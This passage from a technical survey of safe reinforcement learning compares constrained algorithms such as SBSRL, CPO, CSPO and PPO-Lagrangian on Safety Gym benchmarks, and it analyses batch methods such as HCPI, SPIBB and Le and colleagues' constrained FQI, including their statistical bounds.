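PPO-Lagrangian and similar deep algorithms rarely meet any of these conditions. Designers tune the multiplier's step size by trial and error instead of deriving it from a Slater gap, and training usually starts from a random network that nobody has shown to be safe. A known Slater gap and a safe starting policy are sometimes easy to obtain, since standing still may be a safe policy with a known cost for a robot. The assumption of finitely many states is harder to drop. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees the same state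 twice, so visit counts stay at 0 or 1 and the confidence intervals never shrink. CPO's per-update bound applies to neural networks, but it is too loose to replace the regret and violation bounds.

An agent can learn about states it has never visited only by assuming that similar states behave similarly. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Ding and others that makes this assumption through a linear model. If D numerical features describe each state and action well enough for the model to be exact, the regret and the violation grow as DH³√K, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm is primal-dual, and the bound is again on the signed sum.

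*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger safety guarantee for continuous states and actions. Its method, SBSRL, satisfies J_c(π_n) ≤ d in every episode n with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. SBSRL models the next state as an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. It learns this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

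A fully pessimistic agent would look for a policy that is safe under every function the data allow, which is generally intractable. SBSRL instead draws M random functions from the model and requires the policy to satisfy a tightened cap under all of them. If one of the M functions is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe in the real environment. Let q be a lower bound on the probability that a single random function is this close. The chance of missing every time is at most (1 − q)^M, so a failure probability of δ requires

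M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q).

The guarantee's weakness is that q shrinks exponentially with the number of state coordinates. If each coordinate contributes a factor of e⁻⁴, then at δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires about 490,000 functions for three coordinates and about 79 billion for six. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

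SBSRL explores through a second constraint, which requires the policy to visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough for the data to be useful. If the policy with the highest estimated reward already does this, the agent runs it. Vignola and colleagues contrast this with two other methods. ActSafe (2025) explores first and may sacrifice reward early on. Wendl and colleagues (2026) add an exploration bonus to the reward and prove sublinear regret, but Vignola and colleagues argue that such bonuses are sensitive to tuning.

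SBSRL does not require a finite state space, but it does require substantial prior knowledge. The designer must supply an initial model, which can come from a simulator or an earlier dataset, and a bound on its error. At least one policy must be safe, with a fixed margin, in every environment within that bound. The theory also requires dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process to learn efficiently.

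For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and apply the cap to each network's predictions. They report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot. But their proof relies on the Gaussian process's error bounds and on random functions drawn from it, and trained networks provide neither. All the networks in an ensemble can be wrong in the same way about states the robot has never visited, so a policy that meets the cap under every network's predictions may still break it in practice.

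## How the online methods compare in benchmark tests

No theorem covers the deep algorithms as people run them, so comparisons between them depend on experiments. In a benchmark run, an algorithm trains on a simulated task for a fixed number of steps, often 10 million. Results can vary a lot with the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the chance events during training, so researchers repeat the run with several seeds.

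### Three ways to score a run

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend three measures: the final policy's reward, its cost compared with the threshold, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. They favour the cost rate because it includes the costs incurred during learning, which separate test episodes would leave out. Measured per episode, the cost rate is d + Viol(K)/K, so, as with the signed violation Viol(K), episodes below the threshold can offset episodes above it.

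In the courier example, the ranking of the ordinary multiplier update and CPO depends on the measure. Each runs for 100 rounds, with CPO starting from p = 0.1. CPO ends at the optimum, with a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 0.25. The multiplier courier goes slow in round 100, so its last policy is safe but earns only 4. If training had stopped at round 98, its last policy would have earned 10 at four times the permitted cost. Averaged over the last 20 rounds, its reward and cost match CPO's, at 5.5 and 0.25. Its early violations raise its cost rate to 0.31, compared with just under 0.25 for CPO.

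*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark papers compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Leaving out the cost rate favours methods that have many accidents while learning. But a low cost rate alone doesn't show that a method works, since a robot that never learns to move may also have one.

### Safety Gym's result on CPO

Before Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), methods for safe exploration were hard to compare because papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. In Safety Gym's 18 benchmark environments, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to them or press the right buttons. It incurs costs for events such as entering a hazardous area or knocking over a fragile object. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. The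 usual cap for these tasks is 25 units of cost per episode.

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO without constraints, Lagrangian versions of both with a learned multiplier, and CPO. They included the unconstrained versions to show that doing the task well does not automatically make a robot safe. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. In the original CPO paper, CPO had kept costs close to the threshold, while a primal-dual baseline often exceeded it during training. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so the poor result did not come from a rival group. He later worked on PID control of the multiplier.

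Approximation error is a plausible explanation. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, write that CPO's linearised constraints and approximate matrix inverse can occasionally produce bad updates. In the original results, CPO slightly exceeded the cap without its learned safety margin, which is consistent with this explanation.

Safety-Gymnasium has since replaced Safety Gym, whose underlying software lost support after 2021. It adds new robots, tasks with several agents, running tasks with a speed limit and more realistic camera input. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the two simplest robots to stop them shaking, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable. They supplied 16 algorithms and tested them on 54 environments. OmniSafe, a code library that Ji and others published in 2024, is another common source of implementations. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark,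 also builds on Safety Gym.

### Results at a cap of 25

Belouadah and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing CSPO and 11 older methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks using OmniSafe. The table gives the reward for six of the methods on four tasks, with the cost in brackets. Each figure comes from five seeds and the last 100 of 500 training epochs, and the ± values are 95% confidence intervals.

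| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 ± 0.8 (23.7) | 27.1 ± 0.9 (24.0) | 3,232 ± 85 (24.5) | 6,497 ± 74 (18.0) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 ± 2.4 (22.0) | 27.7 ± 1.7 (26.8) | 3,134 ± 92 (24.3) | 6,415 ± 55 (25.5) |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.4 ± 3.2 (25.1) | 6.2 ± 2.2 (24.6) | 3,190 ± 69 (25.3) | 6,417 ± 55 (26.4) |
| CPO | 22.6 ± 0.4 (26.9) | 26.7 ± 0.8 (27.4) | 3,056 ± 82 (19.6) | 6,213 ± 127 (18.3) |
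| C-TRPO | 19.3 ± 1.0 (24.8) | 23.1 ± 2.5 (28.3) | 3,043 ± 57 (18.0) | 5,451 ± 167 (15.9) |
| IPO | 23.4 ± 0.8 (27.5) | 27.4 ± 0.8 (27.1) | 3,124 ± 99 (26.6) | 6,270 ± 290 (30.4) |

CSPO earned the highest reward of any method within the cost cap on all four tasks. Its lead over PPO-Lagrangian is small, and their reward intervals overlap on eight of the nine tasks. The exception is Hopper, where CSPO earned 1,692 ± 70 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 607 ± 475. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008 ± 416, well behind FOCOPS, which earned 2,871 ± 74 at a cost of 20.3.

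The ranking also depends on treating the cap as a strict cut-off. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CSPO, but its cost of 26.8 ± 2.0 disqualifies it, even though that interval includes the cap of 25. A designer who would accept a 10% overrun might rank PPO-Lagrangian first.

CSPO's advantage is clearer during training. After a violation on PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back under the cap, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and it recovered faster on all nine tasks. The results for how often each method broke the cap are mixed. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted 66 violations per run for CSPO and 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, but on PointButton CSPO had more (104 against 83), and on Ant both had about 122. All these runs end with an acceptable average cost, so that average does not show how often they broke the cap during training. Their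 measure of violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, when a multiplier that starts near zero does the least to prevent violations.

### Methods tested by someone other than their inventors

Belouadah and colleagues have a stake in CSPO's score but not in how the other methods rank against each other, so their runs are a useful outside check on claims about those methods.

Whether CPO stays under the cost cap depends on the kind of task. It stayed well under the cap on Ant and Humanoid, but its average cost was at or above 25 on all four navigation tasks, reaching 33.3 on CarButton. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on each of those four. This agrees with the result from Safety Gym, which consists of navigation tasks, and may help explain why CPO looked better in the paper that introduced it, where most tasks rewarded running in a circle.

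C-TRPO shows the same split. Milosevic and colleagues reported that its final cost was within the threshold on eight tasks. In runs by Belouadah and colleagues, this was true on all five running tasks but only one of the four navigation tasks, and its cost on CarButton was 34.8. Errors in its cost estimates may explain the navigation results.

Belouadah and colleagues give scores for both CPO and PCPO, the projection method, on four tasks, and PCPO earned less reward on all of them. On Ant, PCPO scored 1,729 and CPO scored 3,056. PCPO's inventors had reported that it earned about 15% more reward than earlier methods. IPO, whose log barrier needs a safe starting policy, exceeded the cost cap on eight of the nine tasks.

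Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, FCPO, against four baselines on eight tasks, also with a cap of 25 and 10 million steps. Belouadah and colleagues tested the same four baselines, so the two sets of results can be checked directly against each other. The table compares the results for three of these baselines, again giving reward with cost in brackets.

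| Task | Method | Belouadah and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | CPO | 22.6 (26.9) | 20.0 (26.5) |
| PointGoal | FOCOPS | 15.6 (30.8) | 16.7 (29.3) |
| PointGoal | PID Lagrangian | 6.4 (25.1) | 9.4 (28.6) |
| CarGoal | CPO | 26.7 (27.4) | 22.5 (30.3) |
| CarGoal | FOCOPS | 20.8 (31.0) | 19.8 (30.8) |
| CarGoal | PID Lagrangian | 6.2 (24.6) | 12.2 (24.6) |
| Humanoid | CPO | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,388 (0.2) |
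| Humanoid | FOCOPS | 5,296 (26.7) | 5,934 (20.4) |
| Humanoid | PID Lagrangian | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,408 (36.5) |

On each of these tasks, both papers rank the three methods in the same order by reward. Both also found CPO and FOCOPS above the cap on the two Goal tasks. Their costs on Humanoid agree much less well, perhaps partly because the papers evaluated their policies differently.

### How evaluation changes the score

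Sun and colleagues used five runs for their training curves, but for their main table of results they trained each method with a single seed and evaluated it with ten others. The ± values in that table therefore describe how results vary between evaluations of one trained network, whereas the intervals in the CSPO paper describe how they vary between training runs.

During evaluation, Sun and colleagues also replaced each network's random choices with deterministic ones, which changes the policy. A courier that had correctly learned p = 0.25 would then always go slow, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, while one that had settled at 0.6 would always go fast. In the robot tasks, FCPO earned a reward of 96 on PointCircle in evaluation but only about 47 during training, a gap that Sun and colleagues attribute to the deterministic choices. On HalfCheetah, its cost was 5.1 in evaluation but between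 24 and 25 in a separate sensitivity test, whose PointCircle scores match the training figure. The constraint applies to the randomised policy that the agent trained, so the low cost in evaluation is weak evidence of how well FCPO enforces the cap.

FCPO had the highest reward of the five methods on all eight tasks. It stayed within the cost cap on six, but on the other two, PointGoal and CarGoal, it also had the highest cost, at 29.8 and 31.4. The PointGoal cost has a standard deviation of 26 over ten evaluation seeds, which gives a standard error of about 8, so that result alone can't establish a violation. But in the sensitivity test, the cost on both tasks was above 27 at all four values of FCPO's penalty setting.

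The CPO entry for CarCircle in the same table looks like a mistake. Its reward, cost and standard deviations are identical to those of another baseline, P3O, to two decimal places. The entry also gives CPO an average cost of 64.67, although Sun and colleagues describe CPO as rarely violating the threshold after initial exploration.

### Different caps

Many papers use a cap of 25, but not all do. In testing their preemptive penalty, Yang and colleagues set each cap at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent, which came to between 250 and 465. They used six seeds and four running tasks. (They call their method PCPO, but it has nothing to do with the projection method of that name.)

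| Task | Cap | Preemptive penalty | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 ± 59 (239) | 1,096 ± 27 (247) | 1,307 ± 164 (259) |
| Walker | 333 | 3,572 ± 271 (313) | 3,138 ± 192 (344) | 2,785 ± 543 (295) |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 ± 228 (449) | 3,966 ± 193 (505) | 3,444 ± 374 (467) |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747 ± 167 (432) | 3,835 ± 427 (476) | 3,303 ± 1,634 (515) |

IPO would come first on Ant and HalfCheetah if only reward counted, but it broke the cap on both.

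These scores can't be compared directly with those at a cap of 25, as the Hopper results show. Any policy that meets a cap of 25 also meets a cap of 250, so, all else being equal, the looser cap can't lower the best attainable reward. Yet the best of the seven methods in this paper earned 1,342 at 250, while CSPO earned 1,692 at 25 in the tests by Belouadah and colleagues. Either training in one paper fell well short of what was possible, or the task or its cost differs between the two.

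A method's rank may change with the cost cap. With a cap of 250, IPO earned about four fifths of the best reward on Hopper. With a cap of 25 in the CSPO tests, it earned 186, about a ninth of CSPO's reward, although the different set-ups may account for some of this. Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO under several caps on PointGoal and found it stable, but they compared it with all 11 baselines under only one cap.

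### Unequal tuning

The PID Lagrangian method's results can depend heavily on its settings. Stooke and colleagues, who tuned its coefficients by hand, found that it kept the reward high on navigation tasks. In the two later papers, its reward on PointGoal was only 6.4 and 9.4, far below CPO's. Belouadah and colleagues list no PID coefficients in their table of training settings. Sun and colleagues blame the method's oscillation on coefficients tuned for conventional control systems. If both groups used unsuitable coefficients, their agreement is weak evidence of how well the method works when tuned for the task.

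PPO-Lagrangian is also sensitive to its multiplier's starting value. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, a high value often made the policy too cautious, and a low one could cause long violations or oscillation. CSPO was less sensitive to this choice. In the main comparison, however, CSPO used one value of κ for running tasks and another for navigation, while the paper's table of settings lists a single configuration for each baseline across all nine tasks.

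They also tried setting κ automatically, to the current excess cost divided by the cap, up to a maximum of 1. This rule controlled costs about as well as the hand-picked values did, so CSPO's safety results probably don't depend on careful tuning of κ. It did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned fixed value.

Mattick and colleagues describe the baselines they compared with SafeMPO as highly tuned, which makes the test fairer. But they were testing their own method, as were the inventors of CSPO, FCPO and the preemptive penalty. In each of the papers on those last three methods, the new method performs best overall.

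## Batch methods with statistical guarantees

The online methods in these benchmarks could all measure a policy's cost by running it for another batch of episodes. A batch method has to estimate that cost from records collected by the behaviour policy, a problem called off-policy evaluation. Each record holds a state s, an action a, the next state s′, the reward r and the cost c. The behaviour policy may have exceeded the cap.

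### Reweighting old episodes

Importance weighting reuses the recorded episodes but counts each one more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy π is to produce it compared with the behaviour policy π_b. An episode of T steps gets the weight

w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in w, so the method needs no model of the environment. The average of w times the episode's cost is an unbiased estimate of J_c(π), as long as π_b has a nonzero chance of taking any action that π might take.

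Suppose the dataset holds 100 trips by a courier who went fast with probability 0.1, and the new policy raises that probability to p = 0.25. A fast trip gets the weight 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 and a slow one 0.75/0.9 = 0.83. If exactly ten trips were fast, the estimated cost is 10 × 2.5/100 = 0.25, which is correct. But the number of fast trips has a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.075.

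Longer episodes make the estimate much less precise because the weights for each trip are multiplied together. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.25 for one trip and 1.25^T for an episode of T trips, which is about 9 for 10 trips and about 70,000 for 50. Estimating the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 830 episodes at T = 10 and about 7 million at T = 50. Most long episodes have a weight close to zero, so the estimate depends mostly on a few rare episodes with large weights.

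Actions missing from the data cause a different error. If the old courier always went slow, every recorded cost is zero, and importance weighting estimates a cost of zero for every new policy, including "always fast". Leaving out unseen actions also underestimates reward, which errs on the side of caution, but underestimating cost makes an untested policy look safe.

The remedy is to score each episode by the cost it avoids, 1 − C/C_max, where C is the episode's cost and C_max is the largest possible cost of an episode. Actions missing from the data then add nothing to the score, which is equivalent to assuming that they incur the maximum cost. If the data contain only slow trips, a policy that chooses the fast trip with probability p scores 1 − p, so its estimated cost is p.

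### Testing a candidate before deploying it

An estimate can be too favourable by chance, so it does not by itself guarantee a policy's performance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum return and an error probability δ. The probability that its algorithm proposes a policy whose true return is below that minimum is at most δ. The minimum is usually the return of the baseline, the policy already in use.

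The algorithm puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest predicted return among those it predicts will pass the test. It then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches the required minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. A search through thousands of policies would find some that look good on the training episodes by luck, but testing only one candidate on fresh data keeps the error probability at δ.

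Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. The most cautious comes from their earlier paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, multiply each by its weight and cut off the result at a level c. If m is the mean of these n numbers and s their standard deviation, the bound is

m − s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

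Cutting off large values limits the influence of a few huge weights, and the bound stays valid because this can only lower the mean. A low cut-off c discards much of the return, but a high one makes the last term of the bound large. With 720 test episodes, δ = 0.05 and c = 10, that term is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm chooses c using a twentieth of the data it is given.

The other two bounds, Student's t-test and a bootstrap, are tighter but rely on approximations. The t-test treats the sample mean as normally distributed, while the bootstrap redraws the sample 2,000 times and corrects for skew. In a simulation with a skewed distribution and a permitted error rate of 5%, the cautious bound never failed in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap failed about 5% of the time, and the t-test's failure rate rose toward 5% as the sample grew.

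On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the algorithm with the cautious bound found an improvement after 900 episodes, or after 400 when it searched only policies near the baseline. When the algorithm ran repeatedly and gathered new episodes with each accepted policy, the bootstrap version found improvements from as few as 50 episodes. Across all its versions, the repeated algorithm wrongly classified a policy as safe in fewer than 0.6% of runs on Mountain Car, and in none on a small grid or in a test built from a company's advertising data.

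Repeated use weakens the guarantee. The original paper gives 2δ as the upper bound on the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this to kδ. At δ = 0.05 the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and provides no guarantee from then on. The test also assumes that the environment will behave in future as it did during data collection.

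### Comparing two policies in every plausible model

A test on whole episodes accepts or rejects a policy as a unit. If the data are good in some states and poor in others, it may reject a policy that is clearly better where the data are good. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore work with a model. They estimate the transition probabilities and an error bound e(s, a) for each state and action. Let Ξ be the set of all models within those bounds. The method looks for the policy that solves

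maximise over π the minimum over P in Ξ of J_r(π; P) − J_r(π_b; P).

Keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero in every model, so the solution is at least as good as the baseline whenever Ξ contains the true model.

Petrik and colleagues compare the new policy with the baseline under the same conditions, whereas the more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Suppose traffic is either heavy or light and nobody knows which. The baseline earns 3 in heavy traffic and 5 in light traffic, and a new policy earns 4 and 6. Petrik and colleagues accept the new policy because it earns 1 more in either kind of traffic. The common test rejects it because its worst case of 4 is below the baseline's best case of 5. The baseline would fail the common test even against itself, since 3 is less than 5.

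The best policy may have to randomise, even though the problem has no cost cap. In one example with two possible models, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and only matches it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the solution's return can fall below the optimum. The shortfall is at most the baseline's shortfall, and also at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the model errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline, where R_max is the largest reward per step. Errors in states that neither policy visits therefore do not affect the bound. A policy that is simply optimised in the estimated model has a bound that depends on the largest error anywhere in the model, and it is not guaranteed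 to match the baseline's return.

However, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their practical version treats the model as having no error for the baseline's actions, on the grounds that the baseline usually produced the data. This makes the baseline's return a constant, and a standard method can solve the rest. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, this assumption sets every error to zero, and the method becomes ordinary batch learning with no protection.

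### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, introduced by Laroche and colleagues, needs no optimisation over models. It counts how often each action appears in each state in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

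Suppose a courier has 100 recorded trips and a third option, a new road. Only the new road has fewer recorded trips than the threshold, N∧ = 10.

| Route | Recorded trips | Estimated reward | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Slow | 60 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| New road | 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The relaxed version may also take a rarely tried action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. In this example, it stops using the new road because five trips suggest that the road is poor. Laroche and colleagues could prove safety only for the strict version, but the relaxed one was even safer in their experiments and earned more reward in most of them.

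For the strict version, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the new policy's return is below the baseline's by at most

4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − (estimated improvement),

where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. The designer controls the first term through N∧ and does not need to have tried every action often. But the values of N∧ that work in practice are far too small for the theorem. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, a follow-up, settled on N∧ = 10. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the first term is then about 181 V_max, although no policy can be worse than another by more than 2V_max. Reducing it to 0.1 V_max would take an N∧ of about 33 million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) accordingly chose its threshold by how well it worked.

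The experimental evidence for SPIBB is stronger than its theoretical bound. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained each method on it and computed the true return of the resulting policy, repeating this 100,000 times in several environments. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB beat the existing methods, including the test of Thomas and colleagues, both on average and in its worst runs. Laroche and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and others showing that the data needed by methods based on importance weighting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. SPIBB avoids this by building a model, but it needs access to the baseline policy itself, while the test of Thomas and colleagues needs only the baseline's return.

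### A floor under reward is not a cap on cost

All three methods require the new policy to earn at least as much return as the baseline, up to some tolerance. This requirement does not cap a separate cost. In the table above, SPIBB raises the probability of the fast route from 0.35 to 0.95, which improves the reward but nearly triples the expected number of dangerous crossings.

The two requirements can conflict. A baseline courier with p = 0.4 earns 6.4 at a cost of 0.4. If d = 0.25, the best policy within the cap earns 5.5, so any method that requires matching the baseline's reward must reject that policy. Subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't resolve the conflict, because at the critical λ = 6 every courier has a penalised reward of 4 and passes the test, whatever its cost.

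A designer could instead apply the test of Thomas and colleagues to the avoided cost, with a minimum score of 1 − d/C_max, and deploy a policy only if it passes. A policy that passes satisfies the cap with probability 1 − δ. The designer would still need a way to trade reward against cost when searching for a candidate. For finite problems, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines safety constraints with the requirement to improve on a baseline.

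### Learning a multiplier from a fixed dataset

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) address the cap directly in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, which they believed to be the first work on constrained learning from a fixed batch. Their algorithm is a primal-dual method that uses two estimation procedures instead of new episodes. The designer can apply a new safety requirement to old data that doesn't include the constrained cost, as long as that cost can be computed from the recorded states and actions.

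The algorithm needs an upper limit B on the multiplier, a step size η and a tolerance ω. It starts at λ_1 = B/2 when there is one constraint, and round t has six steps:

1. Learn a policy π_t that maximises the penalised reward r − λ_t c.
2. Estimate J_r(π_t) and J_c(π_t) from the dataset.
3. Form the mixture policy π̂ that gives π_1, …, π_t equal probability. Average their estimated rewards and costs, and average the multipliers to get λ̂.
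4. Learn another policy π̃ that maximises r − λ̂c, and estimate its reward and cost.
5. Compute the duality gap from these estimates. If it is at most ω, stop and return π̂.
6. Otherwise update λ and start the next round.

Steps 1 and 4 use fitted Q iteration (FQI), an older method that turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. It learns a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Given the previous function Q_{k−1}, it computes a target for every record i,

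y_i = r_i − λc_i + γ max_a Q_{k−1}(s′_i, a),

and fits Q_k to these targets by least squares. After K regressions, the policy takes the action with the highest Q_K in each state.

For steps 2 and 4, Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation (FQE). It works in the same way but follows the policy under evaluation instead of looking for the best action. To estimate cost, the target is

y_i = c_i + γ Q_{k−1}(s′_i, π(s′_i)).

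The estimate of J_c(π) is the average of Q_K(s, π(s)) over starting states. FQE doesn't multiply probability ratios, so it avoids the exploding weights of long episodes. But it is biased if the chosen function family can't represent the true costs, and its regression must extrapolate wherever π takes actions missing from the data.

Step 5 uses duality to measure how far the mixture can be from the optimum. Writing Ĵ for estimated returns, the gap is the difference between

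Ĵ_r(π̃) − λ̂( Ĵ_c(π̃) − d ) and Ĵ_r(π̂) − B max(0, Ĵ_c(π̂) − d).

The first expression is the dual upper bound on a feasible policy's reward, apart from estimation error. The second is the mixture's reward minus a penalty of B per unit of excess cost, or per unit of the largest excess if there are several constraints. A small gap therefore means the mixture earns nearly the best possible reward without exceeding any cap by much.

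Step 6 is an exponentiated-gradient update, which multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it. With z = Ĵ_c(π_t) − d, the new multiplier is

λ_{t+1} = B λ_t e^{ηz} / ( λ_t e^{ηz} + B − λ_t ).

The multiplier moves in the same direction as under the ordinary update but always stays between 0 and B. With m constraints, the multipliers and one unused remainder add up to B, and the error of this update grows with the logarithm of m instead of with m. Le and colleagues print e^{−ηz} in both the preprint and the conference paper. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because it would reduce the penalty after a violation, while their proof has the multiplier maximise the penalty.

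For a courier with d = 0.25, B = 10 and η = 0.5, the multiplier starts at 5 and rises to 5.93 and then 6.79, so the first two policies are fast and the third is slow. From round 2 onwards, the policies repeat a cycle of one fast and three slow, as they did under the ordinary multiplier update. After 41 rounds, 11 of the policies are fast, so the mixture has p = 0.268. The gap is 0.16, so a tolerance of ω = 0.2 would have ended the run by then.

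An online courier would have exceeded the cap in all 11 fast rounds. The batch algorithm only estimates those trips, and the endless cycle does no harm because the algorithm returns the average of its policies instead of the last one. This mixture is slightly over the cap, which the stopping rule permits.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let M_r and M_c be the largest possible reward and cost returns in absolute value. Le and colleagues prove that, with η = ω/(4M_c²B), the estimated gap falls to ω after at most

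16 B² M_c² ln(m + 1) / ω²

rounds. For the courier with B = 10 and ω = 0.1, that is about 111,000 rounds, each with two runs of FQI and four of FQE.

The bound on rounds concerns estimated returns. Their end-to-end theorem covers the true ones. Let V̄ = M_r + B M_c, which is the largest possible penalised return, and let β measure how badly the data cover other policies' behaviour. If the number of records n is of order V̄⁴/ε², up to logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the function family, then with probability at least 1 − δ

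J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − ω − (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ · ( √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄ )

and

J_c(π̂) ≤ d + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + √γ/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · ( √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄/√(1 − γ) ).

The last term in each line is estimation error. It shrinks as more data allow a smaller ε and as the number of regressions K grows. The factors in front are large. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)^{3/2} is 1,000 and 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million.

The middle term of the cost bound, 2(V̄ + ω)/B, comes from the optimisation and remains even with unlimited data. Since V̄ = M_r + B M_c, the term equals 2M_c + 2(M_r + ω)/B and never falls below 2M_c. No policy can cost more than M_c, so every policy satisfies the printed bound, whatever the value of B. The printed formula therefore doesn't support the statement by Le and colleagues that the constraints hold approximately if B is large enough.

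A lemma in the appendix gives a better bound than the theorem. It shows that the estimated excess cost is at most 2(M_r + ω)/B, which goes to zero as B grows. The theorem's bound does not go to zero because the final step of the proof replaces M_r with the larger V̄, apparently to use one symbol throughout, so keeping M_r in that step repairs the theorem.

If the optimal multiplier λ* is below B, duality gives a sharper limit still. Let v be the mixture's excess cost. Each unit of excess can raise the reward above the constrained optimum by at most λ*, while the second expression in the gap subtracts B for it. The gap is therefore at least (B − λ*)v, and v is at most ω/(B − λ*), again before estimation error. For the courier, with M_r = 10, M_c = 1, λ* = 6 and ω = 0.1, the three limits on the excess are:

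| B | As printed | From the lemma | From duality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.02 | 2.02 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |

Raising B from 10 to 1,000 multiplies V̄⁴, and hence the required data, by about 6.5 million at the same ε. It also multiplies the estimation error in reward by about 72. The duality bound suggests a moderate B, somewhat above the upper bound on λ* from Slater's condition.

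This algorithm also learns and evaluates every policy on the same records, whereas Thomas and colleagues hold back a test set for their single candidate. Its proof bounds the error of each regression as if the previous estimate were fixed in advance, although that estimate and the policy both depend on the data. A designer could guard against this by setting some records aside and running FQE on them once at the end.

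### What the dataset must contain

The coverage measure β compares the data with everything that other policies could do. For each number of steps m, take any sequence of m policies and any state-action pair, and divide the probability of being at that pair after m steps by the pair's share of the data. Let β(m) be the largest such ratio. Then

β = (1 − γ)² Σ_m m γ^{m−1} β(m),

which is a weighted average of the β(m), and the theorem requires it to be finite.

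If a tenth of the courier's recorded trips are fast, the policy that always goes fast has the largest ratio, 1/0.1 = 10. If no recorded trip is fast, the ratio is infinite. By Le and colleagues' definition, β is finite only if the data include every state-action pair that some policy can reach, although they write that β is finite for any finite problem.

Even a finite β can be very large. One example is a combination lock, a row of states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. In a row of 20 states, a behaviour policy that picks each action with equal probability reaches the end in one attempt out of 524,288 on average. The number of episodes needed to learn or evaluate the policy that always moves forward therefore grows exponentially with the length of the row.

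The condition also seems stricter than the task needs, because it covers all policies, including reckless ones that the designer would never deploy. A careful operator will have little data on dangerous actions, which makes the condition awkward for safety problems. The theorem also assumes that the function family can represent every regression target exactly, and the designer usually can't verify this or compute β. By contrast, a user can calculate the result of Thomas and colleagues' test from the data.

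### FrozenLake and CarRacing

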